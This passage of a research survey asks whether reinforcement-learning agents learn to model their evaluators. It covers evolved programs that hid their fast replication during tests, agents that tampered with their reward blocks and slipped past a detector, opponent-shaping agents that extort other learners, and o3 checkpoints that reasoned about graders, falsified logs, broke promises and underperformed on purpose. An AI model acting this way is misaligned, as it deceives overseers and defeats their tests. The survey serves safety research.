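One step later, learner 2 loses reward for its last defection, and after that all five earn 0 again. A defector does well only for the single step in which it benefits from earlier cooperation, so PBT copies it once and then removes it.

A learner without any added loop can pick up the same correlation. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues again counted only present reward and made the learner act at random a tenth of the time. If it had cooperated and defected equally often beforehand, it would estimate 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, so it would defect. But a learner that keeps repeating its last action mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, or cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, so its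 estimate for cooperating can end up higher. In 3 of 5 runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

This result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 ended in cooperation. Those runs also needed a special start, in which the researchers gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and set its previous move to cooperation. Without this start, it always learned to defect.

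To remove the incentive to cooperate, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners to a different copy of the game at every step, which they call context swapping. A learner's cooperation then benefits the next learner to play that copy, which raises a rival's score in PBT. Cooperation fell nearly to the level without PBT, though it still reached as much as 20 percent with 10 learners and a PBT interval of one step. With context swapping, no Q-learning run ended in mostly cooperative play.

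### A simulated news recommender

The same researchers built a crude model of the news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network predicts what the current user will click and puts an article at the top. Seeing the article increases that type of user's interest in similar articles. Users who like what they see also become more likely to return. The readership therefore changes no matter what the recommender does, and the experiment tests whether PBT makes it change more.

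Krueger and colleagues compared 20 trials with population-based training (PBT) and 20 without, using the same random starting points. PBT raised accuracy sooner, changed users' interests faster and further, and sped up the change in who used the service. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

Greater accuracy alone might make a recommender change its audience more, so the researchers also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. PBT was associated with larger changes only above 60 percent accuracy, and with smaller changes below that. They take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can benefit from changing their users. The recommender represents something about users, since it predicts their clicks, but PBT selected on accuracy and would have kept any weights that led to a more predictable audience. Context swapping didn't help.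 The researchers think it suits this simulation badly because the copies diverge and come to need different recommendations.

DeepMind used population-based training (PBT) for the 2021 XLand agents but not for AdA. According to *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, the XLand agents' training tasks changed in response to their behavior. PBT could therefore in principle have favored learners whose behavior brought them more useful tasks. Those learners would have needed no more knowledge of their training than the policy with one number had.

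### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, who studies digital evolution, in which self-copying computer programs evolved to behave differently when tested. These programs received inputs, unlike the learners in the prisoner's dilemma, which couldn't observe anything about their situation.

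Ofria was studying how such programs, or digital organisms, evolve to withstand high rates of mutation. Performing certain tasks let an organism run faster and so copy itself faster, and he wanted to exclude this advantage. At every mutation, his system paused, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated. The system deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent and otherwise returned it to the population.

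Replication rates held steady at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, so that organisms could no longer use the inputs to detect the test. This helped, but replication rates still rose because the organisms began performing the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and the survivors could then gain from the task in the main population. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than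 its ancestors.

The first trick requires only a rule that stops replication after certain numbers, although it looks like the work of a system that knows it is being tested and hides its ability. The rule spread because the system deleted organisms that failed the test, so no organism could have learned from failing. The second trick also lets fast organisms through, and it doesn't involve recognizing the test. Performing poorly in tests and well elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that a system knows what a test is.

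Lehman and colleagues also describe a fitness function that compared each evolved program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted those files when it ran, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and all its peers. The program only needed an instruction that deleted files, which random variation alone can produce.

### When the agent can see whether a supervisor is present

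An agent can also react to oversight because its designers show it whether oversight is in place. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an agent on a small grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. The short route crosses a yellow tile, where the agent loses 30 points if a supervisor is present and no extra points otherwise. Each episode has an even chance of a supervisor, and the agent can see whether one is present. The designers want it to take the long route every time.

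Because the agent can see whether the supervisor is present, it scores highest by going around the tile only when the supervisor is there. If it couldn't see the supervisor, it would lose 15 points on average by crossing the tile, so it would do better to go around whenever the detour took fewer than 15 extra steps.

Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on this and seven other problems. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but scored poorly on the hidden measures of what the designers wanted. The researchers had expected this, because nothing in the agents' design addresses those measures. The word "supervisor" means nothing to the agent, which sees a pattern on the grid that changes the penalty for stepping on a tile. It learns the pattern's effect as part of learning what earns reward.

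### Agents that moved their reward signal

Unlike XLand, DeepMind's REALab simulation puts part of the reward mechanism inside the agent's world. The agent moves around a 3D room and collects apples. The program that computes its reward sets the distance between two blocks in the room, and the agent receives whatever reward that distance encodes. If the agent pushes or carries a block, the reward changes.

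Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents without language there in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The table shows the share of episodes in which the blocks' reading was ever far from the true reward, and the true reward the agent earned.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward sent directly, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
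| Ordinary reinforcement learning through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of single actions | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an action the agent did not take | 6% | 13.7 |

The first row shows how often an agent moved the blocks by accident, since that agent gained nothing from moving them. The ordinary agent moved them in most episodes and collected hardly any apples. Its rate of tampering varied by about 20 percentage points between runs, much less than the gap between the first two rows.

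The detector was a separate network trained on labeled examples. When Uesato and colleagues tried it on an ordinary agent it had not been trained on, it caught all the tampering. They then trained a new agent with the detector running, and ended the episode whenever the detector gave a high probability of tampering. The agent eventually learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46 percent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Training could find this apparent evasion by trial and error because the detector stayed the same throughout.

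The approval agents learned from a score for each action and didn't count later rewards. They disturbed the blocks only when the blocks lay on their way to the apples. This restraint can depend on the whole training setup. In Krueger and colleagues' game, adding population-based training made learners that ignored later reward act as if they were investing in it.

In the last row, the agent's policy picks two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one and receives a score for the other. If the action it carries out moves a block, the score goes up for whatever other action was picked, so on average training doesn't favor tampering. Tampering fell to the rate at which it happens by accident. The ordinary agent's tampering therefore seems to come from the credit it received for moving blocks rather than from a general tendency to investigate where reward comes from.

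Of these agents, the one in REALab comes closest to modeling the evaluator. It has to find the blocks that help produce its reward, so it probably represents where they are. But it may represent them only as objects that bring reward when moved, as apples bring reward when collected. Every episode had such blocks, so a fixed habit was enough, as it was for the robot cook whose camera was always within reach.

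### Learning to steer another learner

None of these learners had to understand weight updates. In opponent-shaping research, agents do gain by predicting the effects of weight updates, but those updates are to another learner's weights. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate how the other players learn.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, had an agent play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a learner that updates its policy as it goes. In each round, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. One repeated game is a trial, and an episode consists of 100 trials. After each trial, the other learner adjusts its policy to score better against the one it has just met, as if the agent were a fixed part of its world. The agent also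 chooses a new policy, but the weights of the network that does the choosing stay the same until the episode ends. Training maximizes

J = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₀

where rₜ is the agent's reward in trial t. A move that costs the agent something in trial 3 can therefore pay off in trial 40 by changing how the other player has learned to play.

The agent averaged −0.51 per round, better than under mutual cooperation, and the other learner averaged −2.14, worse than if both had always defected. The agent began with tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, until the learner had become cooperative enough. It then switched between defecting and a strategy close to extortion, in which the other player gains by cooperating but the extortioner gains more. The learner's updates always lagged behind these switches.

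Lu and colleagues also tested their shaping agent against LOLA, an older method that calculates how its opponent will update and takes this into account. The agent won, −0.73 to −2.09. They had trained it in two ways and reported the better result for each opponent. With the other training method, the two players scored about the same, −1.03 and −1.02. Two shaping agents that first trained against simple learners and then with each other ended up cooperating, scoring −1.01 each.

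In these games the agent received both players' latest policies as input, so it could tell how much the other player's policy had changed. In a harder game, where two players collect colored coins on a grid, it saw only the play from the previous trial. It still scored 44.26, while the other learner scored −24.62. Two ordinary learners playing each other scored 4.25 each.

This agent exploits the fact that reward changes a later policy, the fourth of the five things an agent might infer. It could learn to do so because its designers added up rewards across the other player's updates, which, in the terms of Wheaton's argument, made the episode longer. Nothing in the episode showed the agent that a similar procedure was changing its own weights. It is also unclear whether the agent represented learning at all. In the prisoner's dilemma, its network had one hidden layer and no memory, and it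 trained against each kind of opponent separately. A rule that links each pair of policies to a good next policy would be enough. One could test this by freezing the agent and pairing it with a learner that updates in an unfamiliar way.

### Steering without weight updates

In more recent work, the steering happens in the inner loop. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents with memory on episodes of 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In half the episodes, an agent played another learning agent, and in the other half it played a program that cooperated with fixed probabilities that depended only on the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of player it faced.

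Agents that practiced only against the simple programs learned to identify each program's strategy within an episode and play the best response. This is task inference, with the other player as the hidden part of the task. Weis and colleagues then froze such an agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by playing so that the frozen agent's adaptation led it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other toward cooperation.

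Agents trained on the full mixture of opponents ended up cooperating. They defected when the researchers told them who they were playing, or when they had trained only against another learning agent. An agent that knows its opponent doesn't need to infer who it is, so it adapts less to what the other player does, and the other player has less influence over it.

Weis and colleagues describe their agents as learners on the fast timescale and "learning-aware" on the slow one. "Learning-aware" refers to the weight updates, which favor policies that steer other players well. Within an episode, an agent works out how another player responds to it, which is closer to modeling a trainer than finding a hidden square in a maze is. But the other player responds soon enough to affect the agent's reward in that episode, while a trainer's changes come too late to do so.

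Other methods put the assumption about learning into the training rule itself. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses one that works with more than two players. For two players, and leaving out some details, it strengthens an action in proportion to

A₁ + c · S₁ · A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are how much better than expected the action is for the agent and for the other player, S₁ is how much better than expected the agent's earlier actions have been for itself, and c is a constant. If things have gone well for the agent, training favors actions that also help the other player. If they have gone badly, it favors actions that hurt the other player. The resulting policy can reward and punish without representing why this works. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) carries shaping over to language models, but those have read about games and learning, so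 they can't show what practice alone provides.

### Selection and inference in each case

The table sorts the main cases by what the agent acts as if it knows, using the five things an agent might infer. It also separates what training selected from what the agent works out while acting.

| Case | Knowledge the behavior resembles | What training selected | What the agent works out while acting |
|---|---|---|---|
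| Absent supervisor (Leike and colleagues) | 2. What earns reward | A route for each case | Nothing hidden, since it sees whether the supervisor is there |
| Deleted answer files (Lehman and colleagues) | 3. How the reward comes about | An instruction that deletes files | Nothing |
| Moved blocks (Uesato and colleagues) | 3. How the reward comes about | A habit of moving blocks | Probably where the blocks are |
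| Game against the past self (Krueger and colleagues) | 4. That reward changes the future policy, loosely | A high probability of cooperating | Nothing |
| Steering a learner (Lu and colleagues) | 4, but about another system | A rule for choosing the next policy | In the coin game, how the other learner is playing |
| Steering an adaptive player (Weis and colleagues) | 4, but about another system's inner loop | An ability to adapt and to extort | Which strategy the other player follows |
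| Digital organisms (Lehman and colleagues) | 5. That one is in a test now | A rule that halts copying, later a random choice | At most whether the inputs match |

Organisms that can do little more than match numbers show the behavior that most resembles situational awareness. The agents that infer the most while acting learn about other players, and their training gave them no incentive to apply what they learn to themselves.

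## What language models trained by reinforcement show

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Researchers can search that text for a model of the evaluator, which they could not do with a policy consisting of one number.

### Metagaming in the training of o3

The closest evidence that reinforcement across varied tasks makes a model think more about its evaluator comes from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied checkpoints (saved copies) of o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning that came before safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

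In a tabletop game, players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move in it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean a model's "reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside of the narrative of the scenario", whether in training, testing or use. Such reasoning counts even if the model is wrong about these mechanisms or doesn't consider whether it is being tested. For example, a model is metagaming if it obeys an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying. Reasoning about the scoring doesn't count if the scenario already includes everything there is to know about it.

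The researchers ran the checkpoints on alignment tests, which put the model in a situation where it might lie or break a rule, and on capability tests, which were hard engineering tasks that OpenAI uses internally. The training included no alignment tasks, but over its course the share of alignment test runs in which the model wrote that it seemed to be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not simply learned to repeat a phrase everywhere. Metagaming in the chain of thought, as measured by an automated monitor, rose on both groups of tests.

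Some of this reasoning was detailed. In one alignment test, the model has recorded values above a required limit and can avoid a penalty by falsifying the log. A late checkpoint speculated that another language model might judge how believable its answer was, or that the scoring might depend on certain keywords. Another test checks whether the model will falsely claim success on an impossible programming task. There, the checkpoint considered which hidden tests might run after it submitted its work.

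This looks a lot like task inference, except that the possibilities are scoring rules rather than mazes. But any hidden tests would run only after the model had finished, so it had to rely on clues in the prompt and its prior expectations about graders.

### Other explanations for the rise

Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming rose steadily in the log test while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, which suggests that the model wasn't mentioning graders more often simply because it was writing more. Later checkpoints also searched their environment more often for a grader they assumed was there.

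Incentives also affected the model's awareness of being evaluated. In one test, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Under a range of definitions, awareness of the evaluation rose over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. Both versions mentioned the evaluation, so the mention alone can't explain the rise.

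Researchers showed the model transcripts and asked whether they came from evaluations or real use. Its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that training may have changed how readily the model reasons about evaluation more than how well it can detect it.

The model's ideas about its own situation were also muddled. It referred to "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in the same run, and used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. Over training, it more often used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to some unseen source of oversight. In the five tests the researchers studied most closely, it mentioned "Redwood", apparently after the AI safety group Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI", its developer. It seemed to use the name loosely for anything to do with deception, alignment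 or evaluation.

Of the five things an agent might infer, the model therefore reasoned most clearly about the third, how the reward comes about. It was much less consistent in recognizing the fifth, that it is itself a policy in training now. It understood in general that something scores systems like itself, but its idea of what does the scoring was often vague or mistaken.

### Amplification and origin

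The earliest checkpoint had already learned from human text. "Hidden tests" and "reward" are common terms in writing about software and machine learning, and the model already mentioned alignment tests in 2 percent of runs. The study can show that reinforcement learning amplified reasoning about evaluators, but not where the concepts came from, because it has no comparison model that went through the same reinforcement learning without first learning from text about these concepts.

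It also doesn't isolate the effect of varied tasks. Later checkpoints had more training, and the researchers did not compare them with a model trained for equally long on a narrower range of tasks. The rise fits Cotra's prediction that varied tasks will reward knowledge of what their scoring has in common, but more training on a few kinds of task might also have produced it.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya think metagaming may be broadly useful for earning reward, and that large amounts of reinforcement learning would therefore tend to select for it. It is unclear what o3 gained from metagaming, because successful reward hacking, or earning reward by cheating, stayed very rare across the training environments. Guessing what a hidden test checks may also help with honest work. For example, a programmer who expects a test with an empty file will write code that handles empty files. Training could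 strengthen such reasoning even if the model never cheats, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya did not measure how much reward this reasoning brought.

### From that training to release

OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it, and the effect on metagaming varied widely between tests. On the impossible programming task, metagaming fell from 62.1 percent of runs at the late checkpoint to 58.3 percent in the released model. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

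In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The model may have learned to act honestly for the intended reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which, and are working on ways to find out. They add that a model can get through alignment training by working out what the tests reward, and that when it guesses wrong, adjusting the guess may be easier than acquiring the intended motive.

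Training can discourage a model from writing down certain thoughts if the reward depends on its chain of thought. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has accidentally trained models this way. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function and affected three Claude models. If those models don't mention graders in their chains of thought, that is now weaker evidence that they aren't thinking about them, though the error doesn't show that the models hide their reasoning.

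Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of recent internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of the model's turns in ChatGPT. The model showed no awareness that it was in deployment in any of the confirmed cases.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's chain of thought doesn't reliably show what causes its behavior. The model can mention a grader and then ignore it, or act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. A better test is to change the belief and see whether the behavior changes too.

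In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this with checkpoints from the same o3 training. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that only repeats actions that used to earn reward is not reward-seeking in this sense.

The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to write a repeated operation in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. Both copies then wrote code without any mention of these preferences in the prompt. This takes the out-of-context reasoning that Berglund and colleagues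 studied. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

If the first copy used comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 40 percentage points. Comparing two copies separates the grader's influence from other effects of the documents. Any document about comprehensions might make a model use them more, but both copies' documents discuss them equally.

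Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works less well, because a capable model may suspect a test. One model chose what users preferred, reasoning that graders would reward that choice. An observer would have counted the choice as loyalty to users.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little or not at all. Better absorption of documents or greater obedience to authority in general therefore does not fully explain the growth in the grader's favor.

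The researchers also tested honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish its task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
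|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it learned from any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task. One would expect this if it already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, although the documents may also have affected its behavior by making honesty more salient.

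To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. That model's gap on list comprehensions averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. They also trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's gap favored the authority it had learned to please.

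These results meet the definition of a model of the trainer better than anything from learners without language. The late checkpoint represents what its evaluator wants, and changing that representation changes its actions. But the researchers supplied the belief in written documents. The experiment measures how strongly a model acts on such a belief, and reinforcement learning made o3 act on it more strongly. It doesn't test whether an agent could form the belief through practice alone, and the method can't be used on an agent like AdA, which can't read.

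### Why the model follows the grader

Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" to describe both schemers and systems that want high grades for their own sake, because the two can behave the same way while a grader is present.

In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, researchers tried to observe these tendencies in a very simple task. The model has to output a number, and a hint about the reward conflicts with the direct instruction. A late checkpoint from o3's training followed the hint more often than an early one or the released o3. It could follow the hint even when it was written in a programming language notoriously hard to read. It still sometimes did so after being told that humans would review its reasoning whenever it followed the hint, and it often reasoned its way to the conclusion that this threat was a bluff.

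In the discussion, one reader argued that only a model that cares about reward in the current episode would cheat so openly. A schemer would avoid such an obvious trap, since getting caught could lead its developers to change it. One of the researchers disagreed because the model had not yet been through safety training, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from cheating. The researcher added that a model that began seeking reward to protect a long-term goal might come to do so out of habit, without thinking about the goal in most situations.

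The same researcher doubted that o3 was covertly and coherently pursuing a long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks. Its behavior and reasoning can't settle the question, which was the point of the disagreement. Asking the model doesn't help much either, since almost any question about reward set off long speculation about what the questioner wanted to hear. o3 therefore provides evidence on only part of the second condition that Hubinger and colleagues set for deceptive alignment. It could reason about an evaluator and act on its beliefs about one, but nobody has shown that it had a goal extending across weight updates.

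### Measurements on later models

Models released since o3 also reason about tests and graders. Anthropic reports that its 2026 model Mythos 5 shows significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, sometimes without verbalizing them. Anthropic found much more verbalized evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but the awareness had only modest effects on its behavior.

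Spoken awareness can rise on one measure and fall on another. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's assessment of that model, notes that Anthropic found more spoken awareness than in recent predecessors, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed less. Anthropic thinks the Petri result is wrong.

Researchers can look for awareness of a grader in a model's internal activity, without relying on what the model writes. In their shorter account of the grader study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Opus 4.8's internal activity detected such awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. They point out that awareness is not the same as reward-seeking, because a model may notice a grader and still do what users want.

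Tests of what models can do with such knowledge have been more reassuring, but they are older. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) describe eleven tests of how well a model can reason about itself, its environment and its deployment to achieve a goal. None of the models they tested reached a concerning level. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026 but had circulated since 2025, so it doesn't cover the strongest current models. It also measures something different from the o3 study, since a model may think about graders often without being able to use the knowledge to evade oversight.

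METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which more capable agents, from OpenAI, attacked the company Hugging Face during a hacking test. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

### Meta-RL with a language model

None of these studies trained a language model specifically to infer tasks over repeated attempts. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues did so with a method called LaMer in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), presented at ICLR 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, giving it up to three attempts at each task and stopping once it succeeded. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. Its next prompt includes this reflection and a record of the failed attempt. This text carries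 information from one attempt to the next, as the hidden memory state does in RL².

Leaving out the discounting within each attempt, the outer loop maximizes

J(θ) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃]

where R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the rewards from the three attempts and γ is usually 0.6. If success earns 1 point, it is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. The model therefore does best to succeed early, but it can afford to give up some early successes if it learns enough to make later ones more likely. Training also gives the reflection credit for the reward in the next attempt.

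The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by LaMer and by the strongest of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods, all trained with the same number of attempts per update. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. In MineSweeper, the player avoids hidden mines. Webshop simulates online shopping.

| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
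|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than the ordinary model on the first attempt and much better by the third. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that it explores early and uses what it finds. Under the objective above, the later gains outweigh the early loss. On MineSweeper, LaMer scores 0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080, or about 0.60 points per task, compared with about 0.54 for the ordinary model. AdA's first-trial scores showed no clear loss of this kind.

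Much of the gain came from the written reflections. The model solved 56.4 percent of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts when later attempts received only the reflections, compared with 34.8 percent when they received only the record of earlier attempts. LaMer also generalized better than ordinary reinforcement learning to kinds of household tasks it had not practiced. It succeeded on 81 percent of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning.

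Jiang and colleagues measured the model's success, the variety of its play, and its performance on harder and unfamiliar tasks, but they did not examine whether LaMer reasons about evaluation. Their tasks give it little reason to, because the model knows the goal and a fixed program checks whether it has reached it, as in XLand. When they prompt the model to reflect, they ask only for its mistakes and a better plan.

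The method would still suit a test of what practice at inferring tasks adds to training on human text. LaMer and the ordinary models start from the same language model, so they share the same initial training text. Researchers could give both a set of tasks with hidden scoring rules that vary, such as a shop where some graders care about price and others about delivery time. If LaMer's reflections came to discuss the grader more than the ordinary model's reasoning did, the practice would have added something beyond that shared text. Researchers could also change the grader between attempts without announcing it, to see whether the model was using its ideas about the grader.
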